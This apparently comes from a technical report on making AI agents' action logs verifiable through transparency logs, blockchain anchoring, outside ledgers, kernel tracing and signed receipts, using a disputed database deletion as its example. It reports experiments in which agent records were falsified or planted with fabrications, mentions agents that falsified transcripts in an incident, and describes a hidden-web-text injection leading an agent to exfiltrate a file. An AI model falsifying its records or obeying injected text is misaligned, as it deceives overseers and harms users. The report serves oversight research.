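Birkholz and colleagues designed SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) for statements about software, such as lists of components. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes using it for agents. The operator signs a record of each "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a hard-to-reverse change to an outside system, and registers the record with an independent custodian. The custodian runs the log and returns a receipt containing the record's number, its chained digest and the time of admission.

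Each record gives the time when the action finished and the time when the operator's software captured it. The custodian must reject a record in any of these cases:

- The action time is later than the capture time.
- The capture time is not within 300 seconds of submission.
- The sequence number or the previous record's digest is wrong.

Under these rules, the operator could not invent a record a week after the database deletion and register it with a capture time of 14:02, but it could still do so at 14:06. The five-minute limit would also exclude genuine records if a network failure delayed them for longer than that.

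The proposal covers the deletion better than the approval. Deleting a customer's database is clearly a material action. A person's approval is not an action by the agent, so it would appear only in optional fields of the deletion's record, one of which can refer to a signed statement of what the person wanted. The software creates that record after the deletion, so the receipt can't show that the approval came first. The signed statement would need its own, earlier date to show that.

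Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of registration may not match the order in which statements were issued, unless a service's rules guarantee it, and that issuers may register only some of their statements. Emirdag's draft addresses the ordering problem with sequence numbers. A gap in the numbers also reveals that the operator withheld a numbered record, but there is no gap if an action was never numbered. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress records without being detected by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts.

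The April version uses a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree, so connecting an old receipt to the latest digest takes a digest for every record in between, whereas a tree would need only a few. The version also requires signatures on the P-256 curve, one of the curves that came under suspicion in December 2026, and leaves post-quantum signatures to a later revision.

The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. Emirdag works for VERIDIC, which publishes the record format on which the draft builds. A newer version of the draft came out in October 2026, but it has many competitors. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about records of what AI agents do. An operator that starts registering actions now can't know which format others will support.

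### Anchoring a batch in a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, copy and check. Data is added in blocks, and each block contains the digest of the one before. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block by doing a large amount of calculation. Anyone who wanted to change an old block would have to redo the calculation for that block and every later one, faster than all the honest miners combined.

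Publishing each log entry this way would be expensive and would expose its contents. The operator therefore gathers entries into a Merkle tree and publishes only the root. If the harness in the database dispute used batches of 100, entry 4812 would be in the batch from 4801 to 4900. To prove later that the entry was in that batch, the operator would supply the entry and seven digests from the tree. The customer would recompute the root from these and look it up in a copy of the blockchain.

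The operator has to keep the entry and the seven digests itself. If it loses them, the root shows only that some log existed.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out two other limits. If several agents publish their digests separately, their order on the blockchain may reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events, so it has to be fixed before publication, for instance by numbering entries within a batch. A compromised recorder could also suppress the real message and publish the digest of a harmless substitute.

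### How precisely a block dates an entry

Miners set the timestamps on Bitcoin blocks. A block's timestamp must be later than the median of the previous eleven and no more than two hours ahead of the time on the nodes that check it. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Block timestamp*, block times are accurate only to within an hour or two.

For example, if the last eleven blocks have timestamps ten minutes apart, from 13:20 to 15:00, the median is the sixth, 14:10. A miner who finds the next block at 15:10 may date it 14:11. A root in that block would appear almost an hour older than it was. A participant in the 2018 developers' discussion *How accurate are the Bitcoin timestamps?* explained that the network can't just reject blocks with old timestamps, because a node can't tell a block with a dishonest timestamp from an old block that has only just reached it or one that took a long time to mine.

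A block timestamp that is too early can make a latest-time proof wrong, normally by no more than about an hour. A timestamp that is too late matters when the operator copies the block's digest into an entry as an earliest-time proof. A block dated 14:00 could have been public since noon, so the entry could be two hours older than it seems.

An investigator can often spot a wrong block time by checking the neighbouring blocks. In the example, the block dated 14:11 would follow one dated 15:00. If it had instead come between blocks dated 14:01 and 14:19, the investigator could be fairly confident of its time, unless several miners had given false times.

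Ethereum's timestamps are much more precise than Bitcoin's. Since 2022, Ethereum has used a fixed schedule with one slot for a block every twelve seconds. The slot determines the block's timestamp, so whoever produces the block can't choose its time. The network normally treats a block as final, meaning practically irreversible, after about 13 minutes. Bitcoin has no set point at which a block becomes final, and users often wait for six blocks, which takes about an hour.

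Many operators would use a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions separately and posts them to Ethereum in batches. In many rollups, a single company runs the sequencer, the program that orders transactions and dates the blocks. Until a batch reaches Ethereum, its date depends largely on that company. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that users can bypass a sequencer that ignores them by submitting their transactions through Ethereum. The operator can then still publish the root, but it may get a later date.

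### OpenTimestamps

The developer Peter Todd created OpenTimestamps, a free, open-source system for timestamping digests with Bitcoin. A user's program sends a digest to one or more public servers called calendars. Each calendar combines the digests it receives into a Merkle tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction, so thousands of users can share one fee.

At first the user has only an incomplete proof that points to the calendar. Once the transaction is in a block, the program can fetch the missing digests and save a complete proof. The user then no longer needs the calendar, and the proof doesn't depend on a signature or certificate that could expire. But an operator that never completes its proofs may be unable to connect its log to the blockchain if the calendar closes.

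OpenTimestamps does not record who submitted a digest. As with Roughtime, an operator could timestamp two versions of its log and later show only the convenient one, and the customer would have no way to find the other.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues described in September 2026, ties its batches to a named recorder. For each agent action, it records what the model proposed, which safety rules applied, whether a person approved, what ran, what changed, which data and code the agent used, and who delegated the task. An approval record includes the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, but entry 4812 has no such signature.

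The recorder links events in a hash chain and gathers them into Merkle trees. It also chains the trees:

R(t) = hash(M(t), R(t−1))

M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, and R(t) is the value published on the blockchain. If an operator removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches the log. A small program on the blockchain stores each value with the recorder's identity, the batch number and the block's time. If a recorder publishes two values for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

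Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by adding one layer at a time to a plain log. They generated artificial workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls, about 15 percent of them running in parallel. They then edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten positions in a log, including the last two. In a fourth test, they created a fork, a second version of the log that split off from the first.

| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | Edits and deletions detected | Swaps detected | Forks detected |
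|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured records | 6.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchoring | 47.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. By itself, the hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's digest. Only the published values exposed a fork, because each version of the log was valid on its own.

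The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, so it added about 27 microseconds. The paper reports the full 48 as added latency. Either figure is tiny next to the duration of a typical tool call. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to sign a transaction. A working system could do the signing in the background.

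The cost estimates are based on 100 transactions on a test version of Base, a rollup, with the computing charge multiplied by assumed prices. With batches of 100, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a rollup and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to change an entry before its batch closed. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the rollup cost to $22.95.

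### What the tampering test leaves open

The perfect detection scores are weak evidence that the system would catch a capable forger, who would recompute the hash chain after an edit. The chain without anchoring still caught 90 percent of edits, so the test's edits must have left the later digests unchanged. The results confirm that the software compares digests correctly, but they don't measure how often it would catch someone who rewrites a whole batch before publication.

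Changing recorded entries also can't test whether the log is complete, and completeness is not one of the recorder's goals. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the log alone can't reveal an event left out within a batch. They suggest running the program that relays tool calls inside protected hardware, which could prove to outsiders that the program is the published version, but they leave this to future work. An operator might also delay publication to gain time to change entries, which someone would notice only by watching for late batches.

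Besides the artificial workloads, the researchers replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, the coding harness that Dai and colleagues studied. These runs contained only 38 events and tested only speed and storage. The full system added about 14 microseconds to each event. None of the runs included a human approval, the kind of record at issue in the database dispute.

The prototype also fills an incomplete Merkle tree by repeating the last digest, as NovaFabric did before it changed its design. The danger is smaller here because each event has its own number, so a repeated entry would stand out.

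### Comparing the three services

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared blockchain anchoring with timestamping authorities and transparency logs, but only on paper. They rated the cost of the first as medium and the other two as low. The main practical differences are these:

| | Timestamping authority | Transparency log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | the authority, for its key and its clock | the log's operator, with witnesses to catch a split view | no single party, as long as nobody controls most of the network |
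| Precision | often a fraction of a second | as good as the log's clock | Bitcoin: an hour or two; Ethereum: seconds |
| Delay | one request and reply | usually seconds | minutes, or about an hour for a secure Bitcoin proof |
| Cost per batch | low | low | from under a cent on a rollup to about $7 on Ethereum; free through OpenTimestamps |
| If the service closes | saved tokens still work if the operator kept the certificates | saved receipts still work, but someone needs a copy of the log to look for other entries | other nodes still hold the root, but not the entries |

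An authority suits the database dispute better because precision matters most there. A log is better at exposing a second version of the same record and can recover better from a stolen key. Birkholz and colleagues would have the service return to its state before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key, whereas an authority's old tokens all become suspect.

Blockchain proofs should stay reliable the longest. If 256-bit elliptic curves are as weak as Valsorda inferred, someone could forge old tokens. They could also forge receipts under Emirdag's draft, because those receipts use such a curve. A root already in Bitcoin is safer because hash calculations make Bitcoin's old blocks hard to rewrite. This argument is weaker for Ethereum, which relies more on signatures.

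An operator can also combine the services. An IETF draft on the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act describes a SCITT log that records its roots in Bitcoin. An approval could get a token within a second, and the batch containing it could go into a blockchain later.

### Who has to agree beforehand

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed on an intermediary beforehand. The argument has some merit when the dispute is about a record's date, because the customer can check a Bitcoin proof without having heard of the operator's recorder and doesn't have to trust any company the operator chose.

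"Only" is too strong, though, because a digest in a newspaper needed no agreement either. A customer can also accept a token after the event if it already trusts the authority, or if two unrelated authorities give the same time. The customer must still accept the blockchain, since a root on a small network that the operator's friends control would prove little.

The argument is weakest for detecting whether the operator kept a second version of its log. The Flight Recorder can expose a second version only if the customer knows which recorder identity and which blockchain program to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator publish these separately, for instance in a signed statement. An operator that publishes them only after the incident could have run two recorders and named the one whose log suited it better. The parties also need to arrange access to the entries and proofs,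 which the blockchain doesn't store. If they settled these points in a contract, they could just as easily name a timestamping authority in it.

### A block dated 14:11

Suppose the operator had put the root of entries 4801 to 4900 into a Bitcoin block dated 14:11, between blocks dated 14:01 and 14:19. This would show that entries 4812 and 4813 existed by about 14:11. Like the token, it would rule out an approval written the following week.

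The root also commits the operator to the recorded order. Each step of a Merkle proof shows whether to join a digest on the left or the right, and these directions give the entry's position. The approval was twelfth in the batch and the delete command thirteenth, and nobody could have swapped them after publication.

The operator had almost nine minutes before publication in which it could have written both entries in either order. The timestamping authority's token was far more precise, since it showed that the approval entry existed by 14:02:08.8. The blockchain adds a date that doesn't depend on the authority's honesty and should remain verifiable after the authority's signature no longer is.

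The operator could still have published another batch with a different entry 4812. Nobody could search for one if the operator used OpenTimestamps. If the operator had named its recorder or log before the incident, the customer could look for a conflicting batch under that name. The batch contains only what the harness wrote, so it leaves out the database server's own log, where the server recorded the deletion.

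## Keeping a second record the agent's software does not write

The signatures, tokens and published digests in the database dispute protect only what the harness wrote, so they can't show whether the log is true or complete. To check that, an investigator needs a record of the same events made outside the harness. Dai and colleagues measured how much difference such a record makes.

### What readers miss in a single record

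The researchers first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by their own software. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no framework that qualified.

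They then ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks re-created failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs.

| Set of runs | Model | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 |
| Third | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 |

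In 28 further runs, they made aider falsify its own record while it worked. Fourteen of the records left out a reply from the model, and the other fourteen attributed to the model a claim it never made, that every test had passed. These were the 28 false records that the harness's own hash chain failed to flag.

The tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records came from the third set and were lost without any interference. Of the 28 records in that set, 19 were incomplete, and together they lacked 37 of the 412 calls the model made. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent does not accept, and in 14 it had included an argument that SWE-agent rejects. SWE-agent did tell the model about these refusals.

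The researchers also tested whether a careful reader would notice that something was wrong. They copied 115 records and changed each copy in one place. Some changes removed a message, tool call or tool output (an omission), some altered one, for example by turning a failed test into a pass (a rewrite), and some added one (a fabrication). They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Readers then judged one version at a time.

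| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also judged two in five genuine records untrustworthy. The same three models identified the fault in the code in 74 to 91 percent of runs, so understanding a run evidently doesn't help much in noticing that its record is false. The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words.

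Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones.

### Comparing the record with a ledger

For each run, the researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy relayed all traffic between the harness and the model and logged it. Other software logged every process that started and every file that changed. The ledger was a hash chain, and a timestamping authority dated its latest digest.

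A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. Text only in the ledger suggested an omission, and text only in the record suggested a fabrication or a rewrite. The program needed a list of exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

| Records tested | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
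| Second set, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
| Third set, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 on the other two harnesses, added later | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row has two false-alarm figures because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after seeing those records. The program flagged 37 unaltered records with only the exceptions they had named beforehand, and one with the full list. The second row is better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. Its zero refers only to text wrongly reported as invented or changed. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but all 15 were SWE-agent records that really lacked tool calls. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different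 task, the program flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lax to flag anything.

In the last row, the original scoring script found only three of opencode's eight omissions. The researchers counted all eight after correcting how the script read opencode's database.

They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it try to add an undetectable fabrication to each of 100 records. The 65 attempts that used new wording all failed, while the 35 that reused genuine text from the record succeeded. A stricter rule, set before the second half of the attempts, caught all 50 in that half, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

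A log of model traffic can't expose a false record if the harness gives the model the same false information. The researchers set up this situation in 14 runs by changing failed test results to passes before they reached either the model or the record. Eleven of the runs had a failed result to change, and in all 11 the proxy's traffic log showed the false pass. The process log exposed all 11 because it contained the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends to show whether it succeeded.

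### Times and order were not tested

All of these tests altered the record's contents, but none changed the recorded time or position of a genuine entry. The comparison program might well miss such a change, because it matches text and ignores position. However, the ledger includes a copy of the record made while the harness was writing it, which would expose a later change but not an entry that the harness itself misdated or wrote out of order.

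The ledger's own times are also poorly protected. Each row's digest covers its text and sequence number but not its time, so an operator who owns the database could change a time without breaking the chain. The researchers acknowledge this and call the fix trivial. The copy of the harness's record and the log of outside events also form two separate chains, so establishing whether the harness wrote an entry before or after a certain process ran depends on times and row numbers that no digest covers. The parties in the database dispute disagree about this order.

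The study has other limits. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and one operator, whom the researchers assume to be honest, ran them all. The ledger holds no independent copy of a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model, and only the exit code can show that this output is false. The program doesn't check the instructions the harness writes for the model, because no outside party witnesses them being written. The researchers answered the harnesses' confirmation prompts in advance, so the study doesn't test a record of human approval.

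### Four places to keep an outside record

An outside record can come from any point that the agent's messages or actions have to pass through.

| Record-keeper | What it can record | What it misses | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | every request to the model and every reply | what the harness did with a reply, except as the harness reports it | the provider's |
| Network gateway | traffic sent through it | actions inside the agent's machine, and traffic by other routes | the gateway's |
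| Operating system | programs started, files opened, connections made | what happens on other machines | usually the same as the harness's |
| Receiving service | requests that reached it, and their results | everything that did not reach it | the service's |

### The model provider's copy

The provider's copy is good evidence of the model's output. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the third set, and each matched the proxy's log byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, which receive streamed replies, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so a missing copy is not a sign of tampering.

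In the database dispute, the provider's copy would contain the model's request to delete the database, followed by the harness's message reporting the result. If that report was genuine, the deletion happened between the two messages, so the provider's timestamps give an independent time range for it. The approval would appear only if the harness included it in a message to the model, and the provider's copy would then contain only the harness's account of it.

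These copies don't last long. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days in abuse-detection logs. The Responses API, one of its main interfaces for developers, also stores replies for at least 30 days by default. For customers approved for "Zero Data Retention", OpenAI generally does neither, which protects privacy but also removes an independent record. An investigator should ask when the operator switched the setting on, since choosing it years ago for privacy reasons is not suspicious.

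OpenAI also keeps its compliance logs for enterprise customers for 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. The operator could alter the downloaded copy, so the operator should send a digest of it to a timestamping authority straight away. This would at least make any later changes detectable.

### A network gateway

An operator can route all of an agent's traffic through a gateway, which can then log requests to the model and to every outside service. If the gateway can't decrypt the traffic, it can record only which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged.

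A proxy's record of an agent's network traffic is complete only if the agent can't reach the network any other way. Dai and colleagues ran each harness in the third set inside an isolated network whose only exit led to their proxy, and no connection bypassed it in any of the 84 runs. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to a call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. However, a proxy can't record an agent deleting a file on its own machine.

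### Tracing by the operating system

Local actions do pass through the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records them with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs in the kernel, the operating system's core. The tool needs no changes to the harness. It captures messages to and from the model as the harness's encryption library handles them in readable form. It also logs program starts, file opens and network connections, and follows every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly.

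AgentSight then tries to connect each reply from the model with the actions it caused. It uses three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the agent's program started the program that acted.
- **Timing:** the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply.
- **Content:** a file name, web address or command from the reply appears in the action.

These clues differ in strength, although Zheng and colleagues say that together they definitively establish cause and effect. A program can't run until its parent starts it, so ancestry gives a true happened-before relation. Timing alone proves little, especially when several tools run at once. An investigator should keep the raw events and treat the tool's links as suggestions.

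In tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, AgentSight slowed three tasks by an average of 2.9 percent, ranging from 0.4 percent for compiling a program to 4.9 percent for writing code. Each task ran three times with AgentSight and three times without it. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, condensed them to 37, and passed those to a second model, which identified the attack. The paper describes three such cases but doesn't measure how often AgentSight would miss attacks or raise false alarms.

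Zheng and colleagues go too far in calling the points where they record events "tamper-proof", because an agent with administrator rights could stop the tool or change its output. Sending each event to another machine immediately would protect whatever the tool recorded before the agent took control. The tool's times can also be wrong. If it reads the same wall clock as the harness and that clock is 2.4 seconds fast, the times in both records will be 2.4 seconds fast.

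### The receiving service's log

The service that carries out an action usually logs it already. A typical example is CloudTrail, the log of customers' requests kept by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains that each entry gives the time the request was completed, by the clock of the computer that handled it. AWS services generally set their clocks by the Network Time Protocol (NTP).

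The word "completed" matters when the disputed events are close together in time. If the database server's log also recorded when requests completed, and the deletion took half a second, the command behind the 14:02:08.6 entry would have arrived by 14:02:08.1. An investigator has to find out what each service's timestamps mark before comparing them with those from other services.

Some AWS services include the same request identifier in their reply to the caller and in the CloudTrail entry. If the harness saved that reply, an investigator can match the two records by identifier instead of guessing from similar times. CloudTrail also marks entries that arrived late or that AWS corrected, and gives the reason.

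AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* warns that the entries in a log file are in no particular order, so their position doesn't show the order of events. By default, CloudTrail also leaves out "data events", such as the deletion of a single stored file. A missing entry for such an event is therefore little evidence that it didn't happen, unless the customer had turned on data event logging before the incident.

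### Receipts signed by the service

An ordinary service log is only as trustworthy as the service's word and the way the log reached the investigator. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services sign a receipt for each request. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the public key of the agent's owner. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
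2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs it with its own.
4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

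Neither the agent nor its operator holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. The service also signs receipts for refused requests, which an agent's own log may leave out.

Each receipt has one time that the service writes from its own clock and another that the log assigns when it admits the receipt. Figuera uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt is still valid after someone steals a service's key, because the thief could put any date in a receipt but could not change when the log admitted it. This works only if the log's clock is trustworthy. Sello's first version uses Rekor as its log. Rekor v2 no longer timestamps entries, so with v2 a token from a timestamping authority would have to supply that time.

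The log's time also proves only that the receipt existed by then. Figuera suggests that the service answer the agent first and publish the receipt in the background, which may take a while on a busy system. The time of the action itself still comes from the service.

The owner also treats receipts from the same second as one event if the service, token, action, input and output all match, in case a service issued a receipt twice. An agent that really did the same thing twice in the same second would therefore appear to have done it once.

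Receipts are quick to create and check, and they are small. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, not counting the time to reach a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request.

Figuera acknowledges several limits. If the agent never calls a service, there is no receipt, so an empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted elsewhere. A service that colludes with the operator can sign false receipts. A search may also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and the owner can't tell from the ten that any are missing. The largest obstacle is that no service issues these receipts yet, and Figuera sees no reason for services to start unless regulators require it, payment systems depend on it, or customers will pay more for it.

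Encryption can also keep evidence from one side in a dispute between two companies. If the token in the database case named the operator as the agent's owner, only the operator could read the receipts, and it could withhold any that hurt its case. Figuera suggests that a later version could encrypt receipts for a second reader, such as a regulator. The same method would give the customer a copy it could read.

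### Cost, privacy and retention

Keeping any of these records takes little processing, but the storage needed depends on the design. Dai and colleagues calculated that the ledger for the third set needed only 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. Their software used 2.78 times as much as those records, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the software saved each version.

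Privacy is a harder problem, because a gateway or tracing tool that captures readable messages will also capture passwords, personal data and business secrets, and the operator then has a second copy to protect. Keeping only digests, as Sello does for inputs and outputs, reduces the risk. But a digest can only confirm a text that somebody else has kept, so it can't restore a message the harness left out. An operator could instead encrypt the full copy and give the key to an outside party, who would release it only after an incident.

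Outside copies also expire on different schedules. A customer who complains after five weeks may find that the harness log still exists but the provider's copy is gone. Both sides should request the copies that expire soonest first and have each copy's digest timestamped on arrival.

### When two records share an operator or a clock

If the operator runs both the harness and the gateway, matching logs are weak evidence against forgery, because the operator could have changed both. A match is still useful evidence against honest mistakes, such as SWE-agent's lost tool calls, and against tampering by an agent that can change only its own machine, like the agents that falsified parts of their transcripts in the July 2026 incident. A mismatch is informative in either case, because someone has to explain it and an operator who forged one log would have had good reason to make the other agree.

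Two recorders on one machine share a clock, so their timestamps will match even if the clock is wrong, and the match doesn't confirm the date. An investigator can still use the timestamps to put events from both records in order, as long as nobody adjusted the clock between those events, because the error affects both records equally. The same is true of two machines that take their time from one faulty server, except that small differences remain between their clocks.

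Two records can share a source. If the harness sends both the model and a monitoring service a message that a person approved a deletion, the model provider and the monitoring service will each have an authentic copy of the same claim. An investigator should ask how each record-keeper learned of an event before counting its log as separate evidence.

### The click at 14:02:07.6

Suppose approvals in the database dispute went through a service that a third company runs, and its log has an entry for a click on "approve" at 14:02:07.6. That entry would be missing if nobody had approved the deletion, whereas the harness log would look the same either way.

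The database server recorded the deletion one second later, at 14:02:08.6, and its clock was accurate to within 0.05 seconds. The click therefore came first as long as the approval service's clock was less than 0.95 seconds slow. The clock error on a machine that uses NTP is normally far smaller than that, but the company should produce its clock records for that afternoon.

The harness's times also fit. When corrected using the NTP exchange at 14:05, the timestamp of entry 4812 is about 14:02:07.8. That is a fifth of a second after the click, a plausible delay for the approval to reach the harness.

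The customer can still ask what the person approved. If the approval service stored only the click, the person might have been approving a routine backup. If it also stored the text on the screen or a digest of the exact command, the investigator can compare that with the command the database server received. The customer can also ask who clicked, because the log shows only which account was used. An agent with access to that account might have approved its own request. A login step on a separate device, such as the employee's phone, would make that much less likely.

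The investigator can also use the approval service's log to check the claim that someone refused the deletion first. The investigator should ask for every request and answer in the case, including refusals and requests that expired. With only the entry that matches 4812, the investigator couldn't check whether the operator had left out other relevant entries.

A small change to the system would have made the clocks unnecessary. The approval service could have issued a fresh random number with each approval, and the harness could have included it in the delete command. If the database server had logged the number on arrival, the log would have shown that the approval came before the command, because nobody could have known the number before the approval was issued.

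## Merging logs whose clocks disagree

The logs in the database dispute come from the harness, the database server and the approval service, each of which has its own clock. An investigator who sorted the entries by recorded time would put the deletion before the command that caused it. Digital forensic examiners have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, mostly with records from seized computers, and their methods also suit agents' logs.

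Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) survey this research in their *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). They cite a 2024 poll in which 80 percent of practitioners reported using timelines often or almost always. They conclude that researchers still need to work out how uncertainty arises at each stage of an investigation and carries over to the next.

### Collecting the logs

The investigator first copies every log, because ordinary use overwrites evidence and deleting a cloud machine can delete its logs too. While each machine is still running, the investigator also compares its clock with a trusted one and writes down both readings. Boyd and Forster recommended this for seized computers in 2004, as Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) note in *Was the clock correct?*

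The comparison shows the clock's error only at the time of collection. In the dispute, the harness machine could have corrected its clock after the NTP exchange at 14:05, so an investigator who arrived the next morning would find it accurate. Dreier, Vanini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond timestamps*, point out that timeline tools usually apply one correction to a whole timeline, so they miss earlier errors that have since been fixed. Here that correction would be zero, and the timeline would still show the deletion before its command.

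Next, the investigator lists who wrote each log and who could have changed it. For each entry, Breitinger and colleagues recommend recording the time, the exact source and what the time represents. They also keep entries separate from events, because an event is something the investigator infers. The timeline should therefore start with "the harness logged 'approval received'" rather than "a person approved the deletion".

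### Converting the times

The logs may write the same time in different ways. The database server's log might give the deletion time in Central European Summer Time, as 16:02:08.6 rather than 14:02:08.6 UTC, while the approval service might store times as seconds since 1970. The investigator converts everything to UTC but keeps the original text in case the conversion was wrong. Local times are ambiguous for one hour each autumn, when the clocks go back and the same times occur twice.

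Sometimes a log doesn't give its time zone. Dreier and colleagues infer it from two records of the same event. When someone first plugs a USB drive into a Windows computer, one log records the local time and others record UTC. The difference between the two times gives the time zone at that moment, whereas the computer's settings give only the last zone it used.

Conversion can also make a time look more precise than it is. If a log drops fractions of a second, an event logged at 14:02:08 could have happened at any point in that second, so a tool that displays the time as 14:02:08.000 is misleading. Precision can vary even within one system. FAT, an older file system, records a file's creation time to within 10 milliseconds, its last change to within two seconds, and its last access only to the day.

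### Finding reference times

A reference time is a point in a log whose true time the investigator knows from an independent source. Vanini and colleagues look for "time anchors", records associated with both a local time and an outside time. An agent's run could supply many of these, because web services normally put their own time in the header of each reply. A harness that saved the headers would have an anchor for every call to the model, though the outside time would be given only to the nearest second.

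An early version of this method (Weil, 2002) compared the times that web servers wrote into pages with the times a browser saved those pages. In *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence* (2006), Schatz, Mohay and Clark automated the comparison and added the logs of a proxy that had relayed the browser's requests. This let them infer how a computer's clock had behaved over a period instead of at a single moment. They found that real clocks did not behave as investigators commonly assumed.

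Vanini and colleagues tested time anchors on two identical virtual machines. They left one clock alone, set the other back by about three hours, and did the same web browsing on both. The browser's history recorded the local time of each visit, and some of the web addresses contained the server's time. On the machine with the slow clock, they found these differences:

| Action | Local time | Server's time | Difference |
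|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 13:10:52 | 16:05:55 | 2h 55m 03s |
| Opening Outlook | 13:19:57 | 16:15:09 | 2h 55m 12s |
| Logging out of Outlook | 13:29:51 | 16:25:04 | 2h 55m 13s |
| Reopening the search page | 13:24:14 | 16:05:55 | 2h 41m 41s |

The last row is wrong because the reopened page kept its old address, which contained the time of the original search. On the other machine, the same action made an accurate clock look 49 minutes fast. An investigator therefore has to know when the outside source created its timestamp. A service that returns a stored reply could cause the same error in an agent's log.

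The outside clock may also be wrong. Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled more than 8,000 web servers for over six months and found that only about 74 percent were within ten seconds of UTC. That figure is old, and the busy servers that Vanini and colleagues used in 2023 were all accurate. Still, an unknown web server isn't a good enough reference for a gap of 0.8 seconds. *Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) proposes checking recorded network times against reply headers from several servers, so the result doesn't depend on a single outside clock.

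### Estimating offset and drift

Forensic papers usually call a clock's offset its "skew". SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* treats skew separately from drift. It describes an imaginary break-in involving a firewall, web servers and a database.

Two reference times are enough to estimate drift. Suppose a web server's clock was 1.2 seconds fast at noon on Monday and 4.2 seconds fast at noon on Thursday. It gained one second a day, so at noon on Tuesday it was about 2.2 seconds fast. If both measurements were accurate to 0.1 seconds, the estimate for Tuesday is too. At the same rate, the clock would be 7.2 seconds fast at noon on Sunday, but that estimate could be off by up to 0.3 seconds. Both estimates assume that the clock ran at a constant rate and that nobody reset it.

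In the dispute, the best reference times come from earlier requests that both the harness and the database server logged:

| Harness log: sent | Database log: arrived | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 13:41:07.9 | 13:41:05.6 | 2.3 seconds |
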